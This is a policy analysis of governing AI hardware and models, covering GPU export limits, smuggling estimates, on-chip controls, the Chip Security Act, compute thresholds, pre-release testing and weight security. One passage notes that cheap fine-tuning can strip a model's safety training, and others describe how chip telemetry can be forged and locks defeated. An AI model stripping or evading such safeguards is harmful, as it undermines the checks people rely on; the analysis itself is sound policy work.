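The best-known conversion doubles the RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes. A model like Qwen2.5 72B, which takes about 43 gigabytes in the common 4-bit format, fits on one converted card with a little room left. The conversion doesn't raise memory bandwidth, so the card would generate at most 23 tokens per second with that model, and probably 16 to 19. Export rules can't prevent this kind of work, because the workshop, the card and the customer are all in China.

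Smugglers also deal in gaming cards. Connor's *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that US prosecutors accused the head of a California technology company of sending more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China with false paperwork. The case involves both cards, but the $300 million total doesn't show how many of them the company allegedly shipped. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the American retail chain also asks buyers to sign a declaration that they won't export the card. Federal rules don't appear to require this.

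Prices offer some evidence that smuggling doesn't fully replace legal trade. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in June 2026 that systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were priced at up to $1.1 million on the Chinese black market, about twice their original cost. By November, racks with the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, were selling for $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The two reports may describe different systems, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much prices rose. Worldwide demand for AI chips also pushes up prices, so the best measure would compare the Chinese price with the price of the same product elsewhere on the same day. Public figures for gaming cards rarely allow that comparison.

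Nvidia has also made bulk buying harder. Under pressure from Washington, it reportedly shortened its list of approved customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that buyers were real businesses (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Downing reports that cloud companies abroad must now keep 51% of their business non-Chinese.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

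Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, using two methods. The diversion estimate starts with public allegations about chips diverted from legal supply chains, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false reports and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. The result was 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

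The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year in most periods. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. This gave an estimate of 700,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this with the diversion estimate, which it weighted more heavily, to get its central figure and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

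Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power allegedly diverted. Epoch AI treats both as uncertain and says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The assumed detection rate affects the smuggling estimate even more. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Epoch AI gives the top of its range for this rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

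Other estimates provide only limited support. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. But Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on that study, and a third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, used it as a starting point, so the three may share some errors.

All the chips that Epoch AI lists by model are data-centre chips. Its estimate is strong evidence that chips get past export controls, but it gives no figure for smuggled gaming cards. Estimating that figure would require separate evidence, such as customs seizures or Chinese resale listings.

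### Whom the limit constrains

The limit has probably made large purchases slower and more expensive. A company that wants 10,000 RTX 5090s in China can't order them through an ordinary distributor. It has to either buy the slower Chinese version or pay smugglers a markup for cards without a warranty. In the cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, smuggled data-centre chips sold for 1.3 to 2.1 times what the manufacturer charged. If gaming cards carry a similar premium, a cluster would cost up to about twice as much to equip.

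The lower computing speed of the cards made for China also matters for clusters. The 5090D's TPP is 29% below the RTX 5090's, so a buyer would need about 1.4 times as many cards for the same theoretical speed, along with more power, space and network equipment. The 4090D's TPP is only 11% below the RTX 4090's, and overclocking can make up the difference.

The export limit has very little effect on one person running a downloaded model, because it restricts arithmetic speed, which is rarely the constraint at home. The 4090D has the same memory and bandwidth as the RTX 4090, so it holds the same models and generates text at almost the same speed. Even the RTX 3090, with less than half the permitted TPP, has 24 gigabytes of memory and 93% of the RTX 4090's bandwidth. Apple's M3 Ultra, which can hold a model of 744 billion weights, has an estimated TPP of about 1,000.

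The 5090D V2 is a partial exception. It has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, which reduces the largest dense model it can run from about 50 billion weights to 30 to 35 billion. Its lower bandwidth would reduce Muse Glimmer's speed from 75 tokens per second to about 56. Judged by whether a control stops someone or slows them down, the V2 does constrain a home user. But 56 tokens per second is still comfortable, and offloading or a second card can make up for some of the missing memory.

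### Whether to keep the limit

The best argument for keeping the limit is that gaming cards could replace restricted server chips. By TPP, three RTX 4090s equal one H100, so a million of them would equal about 330,000 H100s, half of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips. IAPS found that gaming cards also cost much less for the same theoretical performance. If China could import gaming cards freely, tighter controls on servers would make the cards a more attractive alternative. The limit has little effect on Chinese gamers, since the cards made for them are about 5% slower in games.

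The argument for controlling gaming cards weakens as the United States allows more server chips into China. An H200 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, nearly five times the bandwidth and almost six times the memory. Keeping the RTX 4090 out of Chinese shops makes little sense while the United States licenses H200s for Chinese data centres. Supporters can fairly reply that a licence names the buyer and requires testing and screening, none of which is possible for cards sold over a counter. This reply holds only if BIS enforces the conditions.

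Opponents also argue that the controls hurt ordinary trade. Companies told BIS that the 2022 rules were so complex that small firms would refuse legal sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rules, but simplified the calculations in 2023. It also shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies.

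As gaming cards improve, a fixed limit will also cover more of the ordinary ones. The TPP of Nvidia's second-best gaming card rose 15%, from about 3,120 in the RTX 4080 to 3,600 in the RTX 5080. Two more such increases would bring it to the 4,800 limit, perhaps around 2030. Policymakers would then have to raise the limit or restrict cards that far more gamers buy.

On balance, the limit is worth keeping as long as BIS licenses few H200s for China and gaming cards remain a realistic substitute for them. If licensed server chips reach China in large numbers, bulk buyers will have little reason to collect gaming cards, and the limit will mostly inconvenience shops and their customers. Either way, it has done almost nothing to control people who run published models. A stricter version aimed at them would have to limit memory and bandwidth, which would affect many ordinary computers as well as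 gaming cards. It would also not cover machines already sold. The present rules give governments no way to check where a card is after its sale, a gap that proposals such as the Chip Security Act address.

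## Controls built into chips, and the cards already sold

Export rules apply when a chip changes hands. An on-chip mechanism, a function built into a chip that reports on or restricts its use, would keep working after the sale. Researchers have designed such mechanisms mainly for data-centre chips, and gaming cards raise different problems. Anyone assessing a proposal for consumer cards can ask whether it covers cards already sold, works on offline machines, affects individuals who own a single card, and distinguishes harmful from harmless use.

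### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

A chip can be at most 150 kilometres from a server for each millisecond it takes to reply. If it answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is less than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in under 25 milliseconds. Replies can be late for innocent reasons, such as a busy network, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to show which country a chip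 is in.

Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for location checks and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the replies. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A software update could therefore bring location checks to some data-centre chips already in use, if their owners install it. Nvidia doesn't offer the same protected mode on its gaming cards.

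Home connections make the check less precise. A broadband line commonly adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay, which widens the circle's radius to between 1,500 and 3,000 kilometres. At the upper end, a circle around Singapore includes Guangzhou. An offline card can't respond, so the check can't distinguish a smuggled card from one in a drawer. Even a perfect check would show only where a card is, which matters little when its owner is legally allowed to have it there.

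### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a digital permit that a chip needs to run at full speed. An authority signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. The licence covers a set amount of time or computation. When it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new one arrives.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip can't work without. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. In another scheme, from RAND, a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires.

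That fallback might hardly slow someone chatting with a model at home. An RTX 5090 can do about 419 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 1% of that is 4.2 trillion. Meta's Muse Glimmer needs about 56 billion operations per token, so the restricted card could in theory still generate 75 tokens per second, the same speed that Meta measured on an unrestricted card. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, but half that speed would still be comfortable. Reading long texts would slow down much more, because reading speed depends on arithmetic. At 1% of the RTX 3090's measured reading speed, a 100,000-token document would take nearly two hours instead of about a minute. A licence meant to constrain home users would have to restrict memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

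Licences work on offline machines because the chip itself enforces the expiry date. They could cover private users only if manufacturers built them into consumer cards, and the authority would have to renew licences for tens of millions of households. If 40 million cards needed a monthly renewal and one in a thousand renewals failed, 40,000 people a month would lose the use of a working card. A licence also limits how much a chip may compute, regardless of the purpose.

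### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model requires fast links between chips, so a chip with slow links is less useful in a cluster. Ansari reviews one proposal under which chips could exchange data at full speed only within a fixed, pre-authorised group, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it.

Nvidia has already done something similar to its gaming cards for commercial reasons, by dropping the direct connector after the RTX 3090. The proposed limit would have no effect on someone with one card, because a single card needs no links. It would also do little to people who divide a model between several home computers, since running Muse Glimmer this way sends only 13 kilobytes per token between machines. An ordinary gigabit network cable carries an eighth of the proposed limit and handles that easily.

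The limit may not stop training over the internet either. Even on the higher reading of the published figure, participants in the Covenant-72B run downloaded data at 500 megabytes per second at most, half the proposed limit. Ansari notes that other researchers already doubt the long-term value of link limits because low-communication training methods are improving quickly.

### Reporting what a chip is doing

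A chip could count its own operations and report the totals. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and power, which engineers use to find faults. Adapting these counters would be cheap, but Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner, because ordinary system software can access them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) agree in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge them. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it could inspect everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

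Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that needs no trusted hardware. A remote server sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, and a GPU that is busy with other work answers late. They tried three kinds of puzzle: many guesses made in parallel, long chains of steps that must be done in order, and large matrix multiplications like those in AI models.

They also tested memory. The server stores a block of random data on the card, then at an unpredictable moment requests a calculation that uses all of it. If the owner has moved the block to main memory to make room for something else, the card has to fetch it over a slower connection. Fetching 8 gigabytes takes about a quarter of a second at 32 gigabytes per second, compared with 8 milliseconds from memory as fast as a good gaming card's. The difference is large enough to detect over the internet.

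On an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, running a small language model that used 2 gigabytes delayed the puzzle answers moderately, and running one that used 9 gigabytes delayed them more. Answer times varied much less for the chain puzzles than for the guessing puzzles. The researchers also used Hopper chips, the H100's generation, but no gaming cards. They describe the measurements as indicators rather than proofs.

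A busy signal is of little use for judging a home user, because a game or a film render would also delay the answers. Both would compete for the memory that holds the test data. Reserving 8 gigabytes on a 24-gigabyte card would leave its owner with the capacity of a 16-gigabyte one. The method also works only if the card is online and its owner agrees to take part.

Classifiers can sometimes identify the type of work chips are doing. Ansari reports that one recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but this was in a cooperative data centre, and no one has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to mislead them. If a similar tool wrongly flagged 5% of the 36 million desktop cards with 16 gigabytes or more, it would put 1.8 million people under suspicion. Even correct results wouldn't show what the training was for.

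### Running only approved models

A chip could also refuse to run any model that isn't on an approved list. Before loading a model, the chip would calculate a fingerprint of its weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and look for it on a list signed by the authority. This is the only one of the five mechanisms that deals with which model someone runs.

Game console makers already decide what software runs on their consoles, which shows that such control is possible in a mass-market product. *Part III* of a series on chips that enforce rules (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests in a footnote that governments could encourage makers of consumer AI chips to do the same, perhaps through a small tax on chips that can run anything. Most buyers use their cards for a few purposes, so the restrictions might not affect them much.

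The list would be hard to maintain, because quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint and each version would need its own entry. The leaderboard that Puri analysed had more than 5,000 open-weight models, and Kurt tested 13 quantized formats of just one. Approving every model on the leaderboard in 13 formats would take more than 65,000 entries, not counting new fine-tuned versions. An approved model can also be used to do harm, because writing a deceptive email takes the same abilities as writing an honest one.

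The table assumes that a government requires each mechanism on all new consumer cards.

| Mechanism | Reaches cards already sold? | Works on an offline machine? | Constrains a person with one card? | Tells harmful from harmless use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | some data-centre chips, by software update; gaming cards probably not | no | only if tied to a lock, and only in the wrong country | no |
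| Expiring licence | no | yes, once the licence runs out | yes, if the lock also limits memory bandwidth | no |
| Link limit | no | yes | no | no |
| Workload reporting | only if the owner cooperates | no, though an inspector could read stored logs later | no, unless someone acts on the reports | no; at best it tells training from other work |
| Approved models only | no | yes, with a stored list | yes | no; it judges the model and ignores the use |

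Designers can combine mechanisms, as in "region locking", which ties a chip's licence to a location check so that the chip stops working if its location can't be verified. This would make smuggled chips less valuable, but it would also disable chips kept offline for good reasons. No combination of these mechanisms would affect cards already sold.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari reviewed published work, without running new tests, and rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

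| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | near-term in software; requires R&D when built into hardware |
| Off-switch controlled by an expiring licence | requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Link limits | speculative inside the chip; near-term as outside limits on cluster size |
| Counting computation on the chip | requires R&D |

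None of the twenty controls puts a list of approved models inside a chip, although cloud companies can already refuse to run an unlicensed model on their own machines. The location rating may be too low, because Ansari's definition would count the software version as deployable once it has a working prototype.

Eight of the twenty have a version in the top category of Ansari's summary: cloud billing records, workload classification in cooperative data centres, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, physical inspection, refusal of cloud access, export controls and compulsory reporting of large training runs. All work through a cloud company, a large building, a border or a legal filing. Only export controls affect gaming cards much, and they stop applying once a card is sold.

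Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Manufacturers would keep selling unrestricted cards during development. Under the middle assumption about retirement, 44% of the memory on those cards would still be in use five years after their sales ended.

Ansari also argues that the security a chip needs depends on who might attack it. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but not practically on thousands. A mechanism therefore doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. This standard is sensible for data centres but not for gaming cards, because no government inspects the insides of home computers.

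Most of the mechanisms also target training, but people who use gaming cards for AI mainly run models on them. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing the computing power used to run models.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling, is the closest any on-chip mechanism has come to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Eight House members from both parties then introduced their own version, which would require companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted unlicensed chips to be unable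 to start up. Later that year, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* proposed adding the bill to the annual defence act.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department can choose software, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic" audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. The bill could therefore take effect without any new function in a chip.

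Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that predictable inspections give owners time to move chips and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is persuasive, because nuclear inspectors give short notice to prevent the same problem. The one-year deadline is harder to fault, because it is already shorter than the shortest estimate for developing on-chip metering. It allows time for location checks in software and little else.

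The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but the H100 demonstration makes Foster's account believable. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, though tracking chips is much easier when the customer chooses to use such a tool than when the chips are smuggled.

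By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put the bill and two other export measures into the defence act, prompting Beijing to protest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress could release the defence text within days. As of 5 December the measures are close to passage but not law.

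The act could apply to some gaming cards. The bill introduced in 2025 covered the export classes for advanced chips, which include gaming cards above the 4,800 limit, such as the RTX 5090. If the final text keeps that definition, an RTX 5090 sent abroad could need a security mechanism, while the same card sold in an American shop would not. An analyst should check the final definition and the mechanism that Commerce chooses. Either way, the act concerns where chips are, and the committee's text would not restrict what owners run on them.

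### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried building a limit into consumer cards. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards faster than shops could stock them. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The company wanted more cards to reach gamers, and it sold miners a separate line of chips. In May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, but cards already sold kept their full speed.

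The first version of the lock failed within weeks, and by May 2022, about 15 months after the first announcement, freely available software restored full mining speed on the limited cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, which removed the reason for the lock. It is hard to say whether the lock helped gamers, because card prices stayed well above list prices into 2022 but might have been higher without it.

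A similar lock on AI use would be harder to make work. Ethereum mining was one well-defined calculation that games don't use, so Nvidia could slow it without affecting gamers. Language models rely on matrix multiplication, which is also used by the AI features Nvidia sells to gamers, such as image sharpening. An AI lock would also have to hold for as long as the card worked, whereas the mining lock was needed only until mining stopped being profitable.

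Supporters of on-chip controls can reply that Nvidia's lock was a commercial measure, and that a licence enforced by circuits throughout the chip would be much harder to defeat. That is probably true, though no one has built one for a gaming card. They can also argue that a temporary lock buys time, but in the middle growth scenario, cards sold during the first 15 months of a restriction would hold only a little over a quarter of all desktop card memory by the end of that period. The Nvidia episode shows that once a method of removing a lock becomes public, the lock can fail on every card of that type at once, though it can't show how long a better lock would last.

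### The argument for exempting consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie support strong hardware controls on data-centre chips but argue for leaving consumer cards out. They consider international agreements that rely on a sealed processor beside each AI chip to verify or enforce rules. Under such agreements, governments could exempt powerful consumer chips, register them or ban their sale. Aarne and Petrie think exemption would probably work if governments make reasonable efforts to keep the cards unsuited to large-scale computing and to prevent anyone from stockpiling them.

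Their case has four premises. Nobody can train a frontier model at home. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would notice a company or state collecting consumer cards in bulk. Nobody could recall the cards already sold, so restrictions on new ones would do little to hinder malicious users. And those users would probably lack the weights of powerful models, because the same hardware controls would protect the developers' systems.

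The evidence for the premise about training is good. Pluralis-8B, the largest known run that relied mainly on consumer cards, used about 1/32,000 as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. Aarne and Petrie go further and say that training very powerful models across many homes is unlikely ever to be feasible. "Ever" is a strong word, because internet training runs have grown 20-fold a year. But that growth has come mostly from data-centre chips, so home computers will probably contribute little even if internet training reaches the frontier.

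The premise about stockpiling is weaker. Inspectors would probably notice the power draw of a million cards, but a buyer with government support would not need to hide them, and the inspections Aarne and Petrie have in mind would require an agreement that doesn't exist. Smaller groups of cards are harder to detect. The 1,400 RTX 3090s that could complete 10,000 long agent tasks a day would draw about half a megawatt at their rated power, as much as many ordinary businesses use. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could obtain small amounts of computing power this way.

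The premise about old cards is strongest for the next five years or so. Over ten years it becomes uncertain, because anywhere from 2% to 35% of today's memory could still be in use. A government planning for the late 2030s could reasonably argue that locks have to start at some point. But old cards also become more useful while they last. The RTX 3090 dates from 2020 and runs open-weight models from 2026 that are far more capable than anything available when it was made. Few of today's cards may remain in 2036, but those that do will probably run better models than any gaming card can today.

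The premise about weights has the most serious problem, because some developers publish theirs. Hardware controls can help a developer prevent theft of its weights, but they can't protect weights that it gives away. DeepSeek had published R1 three months before Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Developers have since published much stronger models, and the best that a malicious user can run on one gaming card are about a year behind the frontier.

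Aarne and Petrie could defend a weaker version of the premise. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will keep the most capable models and can use them to build better defences, so a model that would be dangerous when first developed is less so by the time others have it. This argument holds where defenders act on the warning, but less well for harms such as fraud, where the victims are individuals without such defences. It also assumes that a year is long enough to prepare.

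If the premise about weights is false, private users with gaming cards pose more risk than Aarne and Petrie expected, but that alone doesn't justify putting locks on consumer cards. Aarne and Petrie consider this case and answer that most mechanisms against malicious use suit consumer chips poorly, and that the old cards would remain available anyway. Governments would then have to rely on law enforcement and intelligence agencies, helped by AI. The table of mechanisms supports this answer, since none of the five works on gaming cards already sold or distinguishes harmful use. Consumer cards can now run models that matter, but exempting them is still the better policy because locks on new cards would do little about this for years.

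That conclusion would be weaker if a mechanism could reliably assess how a chip is used without exposing what its owner is doing. It would also be weaker if a new class of dangerous models needed hardware that people don't yet have at home, because a lock on that hardware would then apply to everyone able to run those models.

### Privacy, repair and ownership

Workload reports could reveal a great deal about a person. Someone who runs a model at home to discuss an illness or a legal problem may do so because nobody else can see the conversation. Ansari reviews designs that reveal less, such as anonymous location signals or a sealed processor that confirms a single fact about a computation. These would help, but Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict. Some loss of privacy may be reasonable for a company that trains frontier models, but it is harder to justify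 for millions of people whose cards could run only published models anyway.

Tamper protection conflicts with repair. Some designs wipe the chip's keys or permanently disable it when they detect an intrusion, and replacing a faulty memory chip might trigger the same response. Manufacturers could seal only the processor, which would keep most repairs possible but do less to prevent conversions such as the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090. They could also authorise certain workshops to do repairs, but that would raise prices and leave owners in many countries without one nearby.

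The ownership objection is that a buyer who has paid for a card should decide what it does. Supporters can point to the restrictions people accept on consoles and phones, but buyers know about those in advance and can choose an ordinary PC instead. A lock on all new cards would remove that choice and leave owners dependent on the licensing authority for as long as they kept the card. If the authority closed or its servers failed, the cards would stop working unless the designers had made them unlock by default, in which case anyone willing to wait could escape the restriction. A region lock could also disable a card that its owner had legally taken or sold abroad.

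Governments have a similar objection. Ansari warns that the ability to disable chips remotely would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers, and that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. One remedy would require several countries to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. China's internet regulator has asked whether American graphics products contain backdoors. An off-switch in every gaming card would confirm that suspicion and give buyers a reason to prefer other suppliers, including Chinese ones not subject to US rules.

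## Choosing controls for models that are already trained

Locks on new gaming cards would do little for years about the machines people already own, so limiting the harm from a finished model requires other controls. Depending on the model, those still able to act may include the company that holds the weights, the companies that rent out computing power, and the people and institutions that would be harmed by misuse.

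### A decision procedure

An assessment should start with who holds the weights. If only the developer and its cloud partners have them, every user depends on a company that can refuse service, so controls on access can work. If the developer has published them, users refused by one holder can get the weights elsewhere. A few cases lie in between, such as weights shared with a small group of laboratories. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks authorities might still stop such weights from spreading, but could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It is safer to treat shared weights as published unless the list of holders is short.

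The analyst then works out how much hardware the specific misuse they are worried about needs, because "misuse" in general has no hardware requirement. One person planning a fraud needs one copy of a model, while a group that wants thousands of agents working every day needs many. The size of the model's file gives the memory needed for one copy, and the number of tokens needed per day divided by a machine's daily output gives the number of machines.

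The last step is to find out who owns hardware of that kind. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the price of eight H100s at $200,000 to $300,000, so companies own most such servers and other people rent them. A government can realistically impose rules on a few dozen hosting companies, but not on the owners of the 5 million desktop cards with 24 gigabytes or more of memory.

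### Three models, three answers

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. Customers reach it through Anthropic or a cloud company, and both can check customers' identities, filter the model's output, limit usage and close accounts. These controls work regardless of the user's hardware, but only until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 748 billion weights. They take up 510 gigabytes and fit on a server with eight H100s, so most people who want to run the model will rent one, and the hosting company can check them. But Axel Labs ran it at 42.8 tokens per second on a machine with one gaming card and a great deal of main memory. Controls on servers therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for one determined person to run the model. They matter more for large-scale use. Completing 10,000 agent tasks a day,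 each requiring the model to write 500,000 tokens, would take at least 1,350 machines like Axel Labs'. A group working at that scale would almost certainly rent data-centre chips instead, which gives the hosting company a chance to notice.

Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, and on many smaller cards with offloading. Nobody can deny the model to a user who already has the file and the card. The remaining controls are laws against the harmful act, any protection the intended victims have, and decisions about the next model.

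| | Closed model in the cloud | Very large open-weight model | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
| Who holds the weights | the developer and its partners | anyone | anyone |
| Who owns suitable hardware | a few firms | hosting companies and some enthusiasts | millions of households |
| Controls on one user | identity checks, filters, usage limits, suspension | customer checks, if the user rents | none before the act |
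| Controls on large-scale use | the same | customer checks, export controls, electricity records | bulk-purchase checks and electricity records, both weak |

The boundary between the last two columns moves as smaller models improve. An ability that takes a server-sized model this year may later be available in a model that runs on a gaming card, so an assessment needs a date and a plan for repeating it.

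### Thresholds on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. Britain's approach is voluntary and uses similar figures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares all three and finds that none imposes any duties for running a model.

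These thresholds are too high to catch most models that fit on a gaming card. At six FLOP per weight per token, a dense model with 30 billion weights would reach the European threshold only after training on 56 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as Covenant-72B used in pre-training. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses only 3.8 billion weights per token, would need about 440 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds compute, but probably not enough to bring most small models over the threshold.

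Some much larger open-weight models also fall below the line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above it.

A fixed threshold also covers less each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would drop to the European threshold in about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Developers can also make up for less training by using more computing when the model runs, as in Ord's example, and training thresholds don't count that computing.

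The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to apply and work early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and only a few companies come near the threshold. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Lowering the threshold enough to catch models that run on home computers would bring in thousands of harmless ones. Even a perfectly set threshold places duties only on the developer, so it can't affect anyone who has already downloaded the model.

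### Testing before release

Developers have to test a model after training it, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They can keep testing a closed model after launch, since they can still change or withdraw it. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so only tests done before publication can affect the outcome.

That test also has to account for changes other people will make to the model. Ansari cites experiments by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training, and small fine-tuning jobs take a few hours on a gaming card. A tester who sees the model refuse dangerous requests therefore learns little about what it will do a week after release. Testers should remove the refusals first and then measure what the model can do. They should also give it a large token budget, because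 a test with a small one can miss an ability that a patient user would find, as the cyber results for GPT-5.3 Codex suggest.

Even a careful test may not settle what to do with a model. Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody knows how to turn a score into a level of risk. Without an agreed score at which a developer must hold a model back, commercial pressure favours release. Outsiders also have to trust developers' reports of their own results. Three of the four cloud vendors that Ansari examined offer tools for evaluating models, but none signs the results so that others can verify them. Barnett suggests independent audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Either would make the results easier to trust, but inspectors would be no better than developers at interpreting an ambiguous score.

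### Protecting weights from theft

A closed model can be controlled only while its weights stay where they are. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, and a closed model of that size would be easy to carry away. One terabyte takes about 37 hours to upload over a typical home connection at 60 megabits per second, a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and five minutes at 25 gigabits per second.

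A company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold a model's weights, because those machines mostly send out text, which takes up little data. A service writing a million tokens a second sends about 4 megabytes a second. If its connection were capped at that rate, a thief would need almost three days to copy a terabyte of weights, even if no customers were using the connection. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to 17 hours, so the limit gives the company time to notice the theft but can't stop it alone.

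Barnett notes that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware far more easily than an outsider could. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A government that ordered a company to delete a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

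Security against theft is still valuable for models that no one else can match. That value ends when another developer publishes an equivalent model, which may take four to ten months, judging by recent experience. A thief also needs enough memory to run the model, so a stolen trillion-weight model is more useful to a state or a company than to the owner of a gaming card.

### Conditions on publishing weights

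A government or developer can delay publishing a model's weights, share them only with vetted users, publish only a smaller version, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. A licence mainly affects companies with something to lose. Someone planning a crime will ignore it, and the developer can't see what that person does with the weights.

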